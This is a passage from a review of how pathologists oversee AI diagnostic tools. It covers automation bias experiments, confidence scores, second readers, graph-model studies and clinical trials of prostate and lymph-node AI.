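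The tool's future also depends on how long drug trials need biopsies. Loomba (2026), in *MASH Follow-Up Gaps Start With Low Recognition*, discusses what it could take for regulators to accept non-invasive tests instead. Those tests would need validation, which Pulaski and colleagues expect to include comparison with biopsy scores.

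## What do pathologists do when the AI's advice is wrong?

The AIM-NASH reviewers let many apparent errors pass, but they had seen the tool's scores, so the study cannot show whether they would have staged those slides correctly on their own. Testing this requires comparing each pathologist's judgement of the same tissue with and without AI advice, some of which must be wrong. The pathology experiments described here did this with image networks, not graph models.

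*Automation bias* means following wrong automated advice instead of a judgement that was, or would have been, right. It can lead to errors of commission or omission, and two related biases can make these errors more likely.

| Error or bias | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | The pathologist follows wrong advice | The model calls a harmless dark nucleus tumour, and the pathologist agrees |
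| Omission | The pathologist misses something that the AI did not flag | The overlay leaves a tumour nucleus unmarked, and the pathologist passes over it |
| Anchoring | The advice pulls the judgement towards it | A pathologist who would have estimated 40% tumour cells sees an AI estimate of 20% and reports 30% |
| Confirmation bias | The AI shares the pathologist's mistake, which makes the pathologist surer of it | Both underestimate the tumour cells, and the pathologist looks no further |

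### An experiment on estimating tumour cells

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this estimate for genetic tests, which can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. The experts were 25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician who works with pathology samples. Fifteen of the 28 had more than 15 years of experience.

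Each participant first judged 20 images of breast and colorectal tissue without AI help. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with an AI estimate. The AI was an image network that finds cells and sorts them into tumour and other cells. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on many of the others, partly because it was trained on only one of the three image collections. None of its errors were planted. Participants could also switch on coloured dots that marked every detected cell.

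Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. These images blurred after 7.5 seconds, but participants could still answer after the countdown ended. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | 15.3 | 12.2 |

The improvement with AI was statistically significant. Some of it may have come from practice, because everyone worked alone first and nobody repeated the task without AI.

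To count automation bias, the researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which direct DNA sequencing requires. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true value. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (7%), a participant who had been correct without the AI followed it to the wrong side. In another 29, a participant who had been wrong followed it to the correct side. Following the AI across the threshold did harm slightly more often than good, although the difference could be due to chance, so a tool can reduce the average error without improving decisions that depend on a threshold.

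The 7% also appears in a 2025 conference paper, which the 2026 paper extends. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes 28 people with the same mix of ages, roles and experience doing the same task on images from the same collections. The three papers analyse one experiment, so they do not replicate each other.

### Seven percent of what?

The 560 estimates include many in which the AI was right and could not have caused this kind of error. They also include cases in which the participant had already been wrong alone. For oversight, it is more useful to know how often pathologists give up a right answer when the AI is wrong. The two rates are related as follows:

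$$P(\text{misled}) = P(\text{AI wrong, person right alone}) \times P(\text{gives in} \mid \text{AI wrong, person right alone})$$

Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold in 140 of the 560 cases, and participants had been right alone in 100 of those. The same 38 errors would then mean that participants gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 38% of those 100 cases. Rosbach and colleagues do not report the number needed to calculate the actual rate. They note that 7% is within the range of 6% to 11% from earlier research in other medical fields, but this match means little because the 7% would roughly double if the AI were wrong twice as often, even if people were no easier to mislead.

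In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 32 pathologists, residents and medical students to mark dividing cells in 48 images of meningiomas. Participants first worked alone, then repeated the task after a three-month break with suggestions from a CNN.

When participants had been right alone and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 73.5% of the time on average, so they were clearly not just copying the AI. They switched to the AI's wrong answer the other 26.5% of the time. This rate combines commission, where a participant accepts a false dividing cell, with omission, where a participant no longer marks a real one because the AI did not. When participants had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer 77.9% of the time.

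Gu and colleagues showed participants their mistakes after the first round, so learning may explain some of the switches to right answers, though it is less likely to explain the switches to wrong ones.

### Anchoring, time pressure and experience

Most of the AI's influence in the tumour cell experiment did not push anyone across the 25% threshold. Rosbach and colleagues therefore also measured how far each participant moved towards the AI:

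$$\text{reliance} = \frac{|F - I|}{|F - A| + |F - I|}$$

Here $I$ is the participant's estimate without AI, $A$ is the AI's estimate and $F$ is the participant's estimate with AI. A value of 0 means the participant ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its estimate. The average was 0.51, or about halfway.

A statistical model of the same data gave a weight of 0.55 to the participant's own estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. If a pathologist alone estimates 30% and the AI estimates 15%, these weights give a final estimate of about 23% (0.55 × 30 + 0.44 × 15, ignoring the model's small constant). This moves the sample from above the 25% threshold to below it, even though the pathologist has not copied the AI's estimate.

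Moving halfway towards the AI's advice is often sensible, because the average of two independent estimates tends to be more accurate than either, but it becomes a problem if people move just as far when the advice is bad. The researchers checked for this by separating cases in which the AI was closer to the truth than the participant's initial estimate from those in which it was further away.

| AI's estimate | Weight of own estimate | Weight of AI's estimate |
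|---|---|---|
| Closer to the truth | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Further from the truth | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Participants gave bad advice less weight than good advice but did not ignore it. The table probably exaggerates how well they could tell the two apart. The AI was most often closer to the truth when the participant's first estimate was poor, and a second estimate after a poor first one tends to be more accurate even without advice.

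The countdown increased average reliance from 0.48 to 0.54, which was statistically significant. Automation bias was equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 cases in 280 estimates each. The average error in those cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points against 19.4), but this could be chance because there were few cases and the errors varied widely. A countdown on each image also differs from the pressure of a normal working day, which comes from the number of cases waiting.

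More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience, or by 0.18 from under five years to over 15, though only two participants had under five years. Lower reliance protects against wrong advice, but it also means using less of the right advice. The analysis does not show whether experienced pathologists were better at telling right advice from wrong.

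Participants who felt more confident while working alone relied on the AI slightly less, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. A pathologist's confidence when using a tool is therefore poor evidence of careful checking. In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, all eight pathologists who answered the final survey said they felt confident using the AI, but this does not show how many of its errors they would catch.

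### When the pathologist and the AI make the same mistake

Pathologists override the AI only when they disagree with it, so overrides cannot correct a mistake that both make. The 7% rate also excludes these shared mistakes, because it covers only participants who were right without the AI.

In their paper on confirmation bias, Rosbach and colleagues examined cases where a participant's estimate was more than five points off both with and without AI. They compared 78 cases where the AI erred by a similar amount in the same direction with 139 where its estimate was more than 15 points from the participant's own.

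| | AI shared the error | AI's estimate was far away |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of own estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight of AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Confidence with AI (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The researchers conclude that participants gave more weight to the AI when it confirmed their mistake. The weights are weak evidence for this, because when a participant's initial estimate is close to the AI's, it is hard to separate the influence of each on the final estimate. The researchers also selected the 78 cases partly because the final estimate was wrong in the same direction as the AI's, but did not require this of the other 139. The difference in confidence is easier to interpret, though images on which people and the AI agree may just look easier.

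Even if the AI does not make people surer of their mistakes, any workflow that relies on disagreement to catch errors can miss those the AI and the pathologist share. With AIM-NASH, for example, a case never reaches the second pathologist if the tool and the first reviewer both underestimate the scarring.

### Missed cancers in biopsies of the larynx

Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, studied a diagnosis in which following the AI can mean missing a cancer. Eight pathologists from different French hospitals took part. Two were newly certified, and three of the more experienced ones specialised in head and neck disease. They read 115 biopsy slides from the larynx and nearby throat, once with AI and once without, in random order and at least two weeks apart. They classified each slide as normal tissue, low-grade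 or high-grade dysplasia (abnormal cells that may become cancer), or invasive carcinoma.

The AI was an image network that gives more weight to some patches of the image than to others. As in the tumour cell experiment, its errors were real mistakes by the model, not ones planted by the researchers. The screen showed the AI's diagnosis, a confidence score labelled "high" or "low", and an optional heatmap.

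Overall, the AI helped pathologists detect carcinoma. In the study, eight pathologists each read 39 carcinoma slides, for a total of 312 readings. The reported sensitivity was 82.7% without AI and 88.8% with it, so they missed carcinoma in about 54 readings alone and 35 with AI. However, the result depended heavily on whether the AI was right.

| AI-assisted readings of carcinoma slides | AI found the carcinoma | AI missed the carcinoma |
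|---|---|---|
| Slides | 33 | 6 |
| Readings | 264 | 48 |
| Missed by the pathologist | 16 (6%) | 19 (40%) |

Only five of the 19 errors in the last column are possible cases of automation bias. In those five readings, spread over four slides, the same pathologist had found the carcinoma without AI. In the other 14, the pathologist was wrong both with and without AI. The six slides were difficult, with crushed tissue, awkwardly angled cuts or carcinoma beneath a normal surface.

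The AI had given all six missed carcinomas a low confidence score, so pathologists had a warning on the screen when they made these errors. According to Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues, the less experienced pathologists followed the AI in diagnosing normal tissue or low-grade dysplasia. Specialists who missed a carcinoma chose high-grade dysplasia, a less serious mistake. This pattern fits the link between experience and reliance on the AI in the tumour cell experiment, but it comes from only a few readings.

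False alarms were easier to catch. The AI misclassified three slides of high-grade dysplasia as carcinoma, two of them with high confidence, and the pathologists corrected all three. The reported specificity implies six false alarms, so this count may be incomplete. Like an explanation, a false alarm at least points the pathologist to tissue to examine.

Pathologists rejected the AI's diagnosis in 32% of readings, but only about 30% of those rejections corrected an error. In the rest, either the AI was right and the pathologist wrong, or both were wrong. Many of the rejections of correct advice involved the distinction between normal tissue and low-grade dysplasia, which is partly subjective.

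The three experiments look very different depending on which cases the rate includes.

| Study | Share of all AI-assisted judgements | Share of cases where the AI was wrong and the person was right alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues, tumour cells | 7% | Not reported |
| Gu and colleagues, dividing cells | Not reported | 26.5% |
| Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues, carcinoma slides | 1.6% (5 of 312) | About 15% or more |

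The last figure is a minimum, because the five errors came from at most 34 readings in which the pathologist had been right without the AI. All of these rates probably include some ordinary inconsistency, since a pathologist may give two different answers to the same difficult image even without AI. None of the three experiments measured how often that happens.

### What an experiment with perfect advice can show

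In *Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions*, Meyer, Khademi and colleagues (2022) asked 116 people to grade 12 prostate biopsies online. They graded some without AI, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation plus information about the algorithm. Accuracy was 87% without AI and 92% with it. Adding information about the algorithm made no significant difference to accuracy.

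CAP Today's *Use of artificial intelligence in clinical diagnosis* (2022) reports that the AI was a mock-up that always recommended the correct grade. The result therefore does not show that explanations fail to expose errors. The "explanation" also only described the algorithm's accuracy and how it makes decisions, with no heatmap or highlighted cells for the biopsy in question.

Participants' reliance on the AI rose with their general belief that AI is useful, but not with their opinion of this particular tool. If the same is true in practice, pathologists may not adjust their trust to how well a tool performs. The researchers recruited participants through an open Facebook group and did not verify their credentials, so it is uncertain how many were pathologists or pathology students.

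### Would it help to judge before seeing the AI?

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice protects people from wrong advice. They asked 150 lay people to judge the guilt of defendants in three criminal cases. A fictitious AI gave wrong advice on the last case.

| Case with wrong advice | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
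|---|---|---|
| Right in their own judgement | 66% | 37% |
| Right when confirming or changing the AI's assessment | 43% | 34% |

People who judged first did much better until they saw the AI's advice. Many then gave up their right answers, and the remaining difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Agudo and colleagues describe two earlier experiments, on court decisions and on food, in which judging first did lead to better decisions.

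The results may not apply to pathologists, who have expertise to defend and are responsible for the diagnosis. Even if making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice did not prevent errors, the laboratory could identify every diagnosis that the pathologist changed after seeing it and send those cases to a colleague.

### Can confidence scores, second readers or training help?

A confidence score can help only if pathologists notice and act on it. In the larynx study, the "low" label did not prevent the five possible cases of automation bias. With AI assistance, average agreement with the reference standard (linear kappa) rose from 0.73 to 0.81 on high-confidence slides, but only from 0.52 to 0.53 on low-confidence ones. Since every AI-assisted reading included the score, the study cannot separate the score's effect from that of the AI's diagnosis. The researchers suggest a pop-up alert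 for low confidence but did not test one.

Hiding the score behind a click seems worse. Gu and colleagues put confidence levels, heatmaps and similar examples on a card that participants could open for each suggestion. On average, participants opened the card for 15% of suggestions and looked at it for about four seconds. Of the 29 participants who used the AI, 14 never opened a card.

Second readers look more promising. Gu and colleagues combined the AI-assisted answers of three randomly chosen participants by majority vote. When the AI was wrong but the group had been right without it, the vote stayed right 96% of the time, compared with 73.5% for individuals. However, the two figures cover different cases, because a group counts as right without AI only if most of its members were right, which tends to select easier cells.

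Accuracy improved less. The share of marked cells that were really dividing rose from 82% to 90%, and the share of dividing cells found rose from 82% to 84%. Neither increase was statistically significant for groups of three, although the first was for groups of five. The researchers calculated the votes afterwards, so nobody discussed a case or knew that others would read it. Voting also helps less if the AI misleads all the readers in the same way. A second reader who has not seen the AI's output would be a better safeguard against that.

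Training could mean general teaching about AI or practice on one tool's known failures, and general teaching may not be enough. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, reviews a trial in which wrong AI advice misled physicians (not specifically pathologists) despite their training in AI literacy. The pathologists in the larynx study had a video tutorial and a written guide to the tool, but some still followed its low-confidence errors.

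Pathologists could also practise on a tool's known failures, but none of these studies tested this. A pathologist who had seen a tool miss carcinoma beneath a normal surface might know to check there. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues explain that their slides could not provide such a test because they included so few errors that pathologists might remember the answers instead of learning to recognise the problem.

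People who repeatedly see a tool's errors can also learn to make them. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had lay participants classify invented tissue images by whether dark or light cells were more common. A fictitious AI was always wrong on one type of image. In the first experiment, students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten images of this type, compared with 0.7 for students without it. In another experiment, participants who had used the AI kept making the same errors after the researchers took it away.

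Relying on AI may also weaken the skills pathologists need to oversee it. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was in a different specialty, and because it was a before-and-after comparison, other changes may explain the drop.

### Which findings should apply to graph models?

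Anchoring and false confirmation should carry over most directly from CNNs to GNNs. A pathologist who sees "60% tumour cells" or "fibrosis stage 3" is responding to the number or grade, and probably responds much the same way whichever type of model produced it. The effects of time pressure and the tendency to overlook low-confidence warnings probably also depend little on the type of model.

The size of these effects is much less certain. The AI in the tumour cell experiment made substantial errors on many images, whereas a hospital would hopefully choose a tool that is wrong less often. Rarer errors give pathologists fewer chances to be misled, but pathologists who almost never find a mistake may check less carefully. Participants in the tumour cell experiment also had no clinical history or other slides to consult. In all the experiments, participants knew that no patient depended on their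 answers, so they may have been less careful than at work, or they may have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching.

Whether showing pathologists the graph's nodes would help also remains untested. Participants in the tumour cell experiment could see a dot on every detected cell, much like a node overlay, and automation bias still occurred. Rosbach and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which experts failed to reject many false labels that researchers had deliberately added to images of dividing cells. Checking individual cells therefore does not guarantee that people will reject wrong advice, though these results do not show how many more errors they would have accepted without the dots.

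Errors in edges, message passing or pooling could be more misleading because they do not show on such an overlay. A pathologist who checks the overlay and sees no problem may trust a wrong score more than one who saw no overlay. Researchers could test this by deliberately introducing these errors and comparing how often pathologists accept the result with and without the overlay.

Graph models that learn from corrections also risk reinforcing their own errors. Suppose the model labels a tumour patch benign, and a pathologist, influenced by the model, confirms the label. In a system like HistoCRF, the confirmed label can spread to similar patches. If developers save it for retraining, the next version will learn the error as an expert judgement.

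## Does pathologist oversight make diagnosis more accurate and safer?

Pathologists give up some right answers when the AI is wrong, but they also correct mistakes that they would have made alone. Whether diagnosis improves overall depends on how often each happens. Studies can measure the effect with three different comparisons:

- pathologists with AI against pathologists without it
- pathologists with AI against the AI alone
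- one form of oversight against another, such as reading before or after seeing the AI's output

Most studies compare pathologists with and without AI. This shows the effect of the AI but not of the oversight, because a pathologist makes the diagnosis either way. To measure what the pathologist adds, a study also needs to test the AI alone.

### Counting the errors fixed and added

Suppose a pathologist working alone misdiagnoses 50 of 1,000 cases. The AI is right on 40 of those 50, and the pathologist accepts its diagnosis in 60% of those 40, which fixes 24 errors. The AI is also wrong on 60 cases that the pathologist had right. The pathologist accepts the AI's diagnosis in 10% of these, which adds 6 errors.

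| Cases | Number | Errors, pathologist alone | Errors, AI alone | Errors, pathologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the pathologist is wrong | 40 | 40 | 0 | 16 |
| Only the AI is wrong | 60 | 0 | 60 | 6 |
| Both are wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Both are right | 890 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 32 |

The pathologist and the AI together make fewer errors than either alone, even though the AI makes more errors than the pathologist. This is because the pathologist accepts correct advice much more often than wrong advice. If the pathologist followed 40% of the wrong advice instead of 10%, the AI's advice would add 24 errors and fix 24, leaving the pathologist with as many errors as without the AI.

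Now suppose a better AI is wrong on only 10 of the cases that the pathologist had right. It makes 20 errors on its own. The pathologist still rejects 16 pieces of good advice and now follows one piece of bad advice, so the assisted pathologist makes 27 errors. A study that compared pathologists with and without this AI would correctly report that errors fell from 50 to 27, but it would not show that the AI alone would have made seven fewer errors than the assisted pathologist.

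In general, let $a$ be the number of cases where only the pathologist is wrong and $b$ the number where only the AI is wrong. Let $r$ be the share of good advice that the pathologist accepts and $w$ the share of bad advice. If nothing changes in the other cases, then

$$\text{errors fixed by the AI} - \text{errors added by it} = ar - bw$$

$$\text{AI errors stopped by review} - \text{errors added by review} = b(1-w) - a(1-r)$$

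The value of assistance rises from 18 with the weaker AI to 23 with the better one, while the value of review falls from 38 to −7. Improving a model therefore makes assistance more valuable, but it makes review less valuable unless pathologists also learn to accept more of the model's good advice.

### What graph models have shown

Pati and colleagues compared their hierarchical model, HACT-Net, with three pathologists who had each practised for more than 20 years. The model and the pathologists classified 626 regions from breast slides into seven types. Pati and colleagues report an accuracy of 63.2% for the model and 56.6% to 58.0% for the pathologists.

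Most of that lead comes from one diagnosis, flat epithelial atypia, a subtle change in the cells that line the ducts. The model's F1 score for it was 74, while the pathologists' ranged from 19 to 65. For invasive cancer, the pathologists averaged 92 and the model scored 88. The model also had an advantage because it had trained on labels from the same group of pathologists who made the reference labels, so it could learn their habits. The three comparison pathologists came from other centres and agreed with each other on only 48% to 64% of regions. They also saw only the cropped regions, not the complete slides they would use at work.

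The different strengths suggest that pathologists and HACT-Net might do better together, but the study had no AI-assisted arm to test this.

*Screening of normal endoscopic large bowel biopsies with interpretable graph learning* (Graham, Minhas and colleagues, 2023) presents IGUANA, a graph model that separates normal bowel biopsies from abnormal ones, a job that could be done without a pathologist. Each node represents a gland, described by 25 measurements that pathologists can recognise, such as its shape and the density of cells around it. The model reached an AUC of 0.98 on 5,054 slides from one English hospital trust and an average of 0.97 on 1,537 slides from three other centres.

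Graham and colleagues also calculated that IGUANA could clear about 55% of normal slides at a cut-off that catches 99% of abnormal ones. This would save between 13% and 32% of the total workload, depending on the centre. They did not compare pathologists working with and without the model, so any effect on pathologists' accuracy is unknown.

*Graph neural networks in the nephropathological diagnosis of antibody-mediated rejection* (Mateos-Aparicio-Ruiz, Pedraza and colleagues, 2025) tested GNNs on 1,193 slides from 348 kidney transplant biopsies. Antibody-mediated rejection is an immune attack on the transplant and a leading cause of its failure. The best model used a graph that linked glomeruli to squares of the surrounding kidney tissue, and it classified 89.5% of biopsies correctly. The best model that used only glomeruli classified 77.5% correctly.

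The 89.5% may be optimistic, because the researchers tried many combinations and picked the one that did best on the test data, and all the slides came from the same four institutions. They did not compare the model with pathologists or test pathologists working with its help. In practice, pathologists would also have information the model lacks, such as the results of blood tests for antibodies against the donor and the findings of earlier biopsies.

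| Graph model | Task | Comparison with pathologists | AI-assisted arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACT-Net | Types of breast lesion | Three pathologists | No |
| IGUANA | Normal or abnormal bowel biopsy | None, though pathologists supplied the reference diagnoses | No |
| Kidney model | Antibody-mediated rejection | None | No |
| AIM-NASH | Severity of fatty liver disease | Single pathologists and panels | Yes |

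AIM-NASH is therefore the only one of these models with direct evidence on oversight, and review barely changed its accuracy. Its one-point rule gave reviewers little chance to change it, so the larger body of evidence from other pathology AI is more informative.

### Prostate biopsies in three English hospitals

The Articulate Pro study followed Paige Prostate, a commercial tool that detects and grades prostate cancer, in routine use. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* covers 1,613 cases, of which pathologists reported 1,049 with AI. Paige, which makes the tool, employed at least one of the authors.

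In one phase, the AI acted as a second reader. The pathologist diagnosed the case alone and locked the report, then opened the AI's output. If the two differed by more than the protocol allowed, a second pathologist reviewed the case. Of 386 cases, 21 (5.4%) ended with a different diagnosis or grade. Two of these diagnoses changed from benign, one to low-grade cancer and the other to a suspicious finding that needed follow-up.

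The second pathologist may deserve much of the credit. The 19 remaining changes were to the cancer's grade, and the final report matched the AI's grade in only nine. In two cases, the pathologist had chosen grade 3, the AI suggested 4, and the final grade was 2. In such cases, the AI's grade was wrong by the standard of the final report, and its main contribution was to start a discussion.

The protocol required a second opinion in 142 cases, and pathologists asked for another 16. This extra work came to about seven or eight second opinions for each of the 21 changed reports. The study had no control group in which a second pathologist reviewed as many cases without AI, so it can't show how many of the changes required the AI.

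It also cannot measure the errors that the AI introduced, because the researchers treated the final report as correct. A change from a right grade to a wrong one would therefore count as an improvement.

The researchers compared an earlier phase, in which pathologists read without AI, with a later phase in which they could consult the AI at any time.

| Hospital | Cases with extra stains, before | Cases with extra stains, with AI | Change in average time to report |
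|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.9% | 24.1% | 30 hours faster |
| B | 25.7% | 14.0% | 6 hours slower (not significant) |
| C | 40.0% | 20.7% | 29 hours faster (not significant) |

The reduction in stains was statistically significant at all three hospitals. The times run from the biopsy's arrival in the laboratory to the final report, so they include waiting as well as reading. Since this was a before-and-after comparison, other changes at the hospitals could have contributed.

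The later phase also shows a problem with judging the AI against reports that pathologists wrote with its help. At hospital A, the AI cleared 90% of the cases that pathologists finally reported as benign, compared with 59% in the second-read phase. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the small number of benign cases, but pathologists who saw the AI's output from the start may also have been more likely to agree with it.

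*Practical implementation of AI in a non‐academic, non‐commercial Pathology laboratory* (2025) reports similar savings in time and stains at a smaller laboratory. Prostate biopsies took longer at first while staff got used to the AI, but reports then came about nine hours sooner than before, with roughly a third fewer extra stains.

### The CONFIDENT trials

Two Dutch trials tested whether AI could reduce extra staining without making diagnosis less safe. Both were single-centre and non-randomised, according to the ISRCTN trial registry. One of them, CONFIDENT-P, covered prostate biopsies and is the subject of *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues, 2025). A 2026 review, *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, counts it among the studies indicating that AI can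 reduce staining while keeping diagnosis safe.

CONFIDENT-B covered sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes to which breast cancer is likely to spread. In *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*, van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues (2024) describe how five pathologists switched between reading with and without AI every two weeks. They read 100 specimens with AI and 90 without. If they found no cancer on the ordinary slides, the laboratory always added a stain that makes tumour cells easier to see.

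| Cancer found on the ordinary slides | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits of 2 mm or more | 12 of 13 | 4 of 4 |
| Smaller deposits (micrometastases) | 7 of 14 | 8 of 10 |
| Isolated tumour cells | 0 of 7 | 3 of 11 |
| All | 19 of 34 (56%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |

Pathologists seem to have found more small deposits with AI, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.21). In the trial's main result, the risk of needing the stain for each specimen with cancer was 32% lower with AI, after adjusting for the size of the deposits, which differed between the groups. Without the adjustment, the reduction was 9% and not statistically significant.

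Reading the ordinary slides took an average of 3 minutes 41 seconds with AI and 6 minutes 4 seconds without it. These figures come from only 27 timed readings, 23 of them by the same pathologist.

The AI marked 18 of the 25 cancers in its group, while the pathologists who used it found 15. One pathologist overlooked a micrometastasis that the AI had outlined in the colours for low and medium suspicion. This does not mean that the AI alone would have diagnosed better, because it also drew about ten outlines per slide, or roughly 100 per specimen, mostly around harmless structures such as blood vessels and nerves. If pathologists had not dismissed these, nearly every patient might have appeared to have cancer.

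The trial counted missed cancers but could not measure how often pathologists wrongly accepted one of these outlines as cancer. When they diagnosed cancer on the ordinary slides, the laboratory did no further staining to check the diagnosis.

### Reader studies with and without AI

In a reader study, pathologists diagnose a fixed set of slides with and without AI, usually away from patient care. This makes it easier to count errors against an independent reference standard. In a study of Paige Prostate, 18 pathologists read 610 biopsies. According to *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, their sensitivity rose from 88.7% to 96.6% with AI, which cut the share of cancers they missed by about 70%. The review does not report how many false alarms the AI introduced.

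Kiani and colleagues tested an AI that distinguishes two types of liver cancer. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) reports that the average accuracy of 11 pathologists rose from 89.8% to 91.4% with the AI's help, which was not statistically significant. But the AI's advice had large effects in both directions. It multiplied the pathologists' odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.3 when the AI was right and by 0.25 when it was wrong. A pathologist who would be right 90% of the time alone would therefore be right about 97% of the time with correct advice and about 69% of the time with wrong advice.

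Studies can exaggerate the benefit of AI when pathologists read cases first alone and then with AI, because a second look can correct mistakes even without it. In *DeepLNM* (2026), seven pathologists judged in this order whether colorectal cancer had spread in 136 patients. *Development of an artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection system* (2026) describes a similar test on stomach biopsies, in which the assisted reading immediately followed the unaided one. These designs need a comparison group that reads twice without AI.

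Reader studies can also be poor guides to everyday work. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis for Reduced Use of Immunohistochemistry* criticises an earlier study by Eloy and colleagues, in which pathologists requested fewer stains with AI. The four participants knew that every slide had needed a stain in routine practice. They could also view those stains in the first round, which may have revealed the answer before they used AI in the second round.

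### Do pathologists improve on the AI alone?

A few studies report enough numbers to compare assisted pathologists with the AI they used.

| Study | Measure | Pathologists alone | AI alone | Pathologists with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiani and colleagues, liver cancer | Accuracy | 89.8% | 84.2% | 91.4% |
| Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues, larynx | Carcinomas found | 82.7% | 84.6% | 88.8% |
| AIM-NASH, fibrosis | Kappa | 0.645 | 0.636 | 0.653 |
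| AIM-NASH, ballooning | Kappa | 0.414 | 0.562 | 0.563 |

In the liver study, the AI was weaker than the pathologists, and their review raised accuracy by about seven points over the AI alone. In the larynx study, the two were about equally good at finding carcinoma. Pathologists found a carcinoma the AI had missed in 29 readings and missed one it had found in 16. Review therefore added a net 13 correct readings out of 312, or about four percentage points. For ballooning in AIM-NASH, where the tool was much stronger than single pathologists, review added almost nothing.

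These results fit a broader pattern found in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from many fields that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

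The meta-analysis is not conclusive for pathology. Many of its experiments used tasks and participants very unlike a pathologist diagnosing a biopsy, and most did not allow anything like ordering another stain or asking a colleague, which pathologists can often do. In the larynx study, contrary to the average result, the combination of pathologists and AI found more carcinomas than either alone, although the AI was slightly stronger than the pathologists.

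Researchers know whether the AI does better alone or with pathologist review only after measuring both on slides with known diagnoses. A hospital that removed review because the AI did better alone would be relying on it to perform as well on the hospital's own slides, scanner and patients.

### Which form of oversight works best?

There is much less evidence on this question. Articulate Pro used both a second read and an AI that pathologists could consult throughout, but did not compare their accuracy on the same cases. The second-read phase showed how often reports changed, while the later phase mainly showed savings in time and stains. The second read was also harder to sustain. At the third hospital, the researchers cut the full second-read process short after only 11 cases because the data entry and required second opinions took too much time.

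A second read by AI can also change how the pathologist does the first one. In the Articulate Pro case that changed from benign to cancer, the pathologist had already noticed the suspicious spot and considered ordering a stain. But the pathologist knew the AI would check the slide next, so they locked the report as benign and waited for its result. The AI flagged the spot, and the study counted this as a change due to AI, although the pathologist might have ordered the stain without it. If pathologists rely on the AI check in this way, their first read is no longer an independent safeguard.

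Gu and colleagues compared two forms of oversight most directly. Decisions made by a vote among three readers followed wrong advice less often than single readers' decisions did, but were not significantly more accurate. No study of graph models described here compares overrides with corrections, or AIM-NASH's one-point rule with unrestricted changes.

### More accurate diagnoses and better outcomes

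A more accurate diagnosis does not always change what happens to the patient. Panels at the two hospitals in Articulate Pro judged that only five of the 21 changed reports (1.3% of the 386 patients) could have affected treatment or follow-up. In one case, the lower grade made active surveillance (monitoring the cancer and delaying treatment) an option, but the patient chose treatment. The study did not measure whether patients lived longer or whether fewer of their cancers spread.

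In CONFIDENT-B, finding isolated tumour cells usually made no difference to treatment. It could matter only for the five of 18 patients with such cells who had received treatment before surgery. Missing a micrometastasis is more serious because finding one usually affects treatment.

In the trial, pathologists using the AI missed two of ten micrometastases on the ordinary slides, and the stain found both. The trial's safety therefore depended on the stain as well as on the pathologist and the AI. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues suggest that when an AI-assisted pathologist finds no cancer, the laboratory should add the stain only for patients who had treatment before surgery. They argue that the AI missed no micrometastasis that it could reasonably have detected. Their proposal needs caution because patients receive the diagnosis of the pathologist who uses the AI, not the AI's own result.

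Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*, asked what would have happened to patients if IGUANA had been used without review. They examined 220 abnormal slides from 164 patients that the model had classified as normal. The team could judge the whole set of biopsies for 129 of these patients.

| Likely harm | Patients |
|---|---|
| None | 114 (88.4%) |
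| Minimal | 10 (7.8%) |
| Minor | 3 (2.3%) |
| Moderate | 1 (0.8%) |
| Major | 1 (0.8%) |

When an error caused no harm, the most common reason was that another biopsy from the same patient showed the disease. In many other cases, the missed finding was a low-risk polyp that the doctor had already removed. If each missed slide had been the patient's only one, 57% of the errors would have caused some harm. The other biopsies therefore provided much of the protection, so the result may not apply to diseases that doctors diagnose from a single sample.

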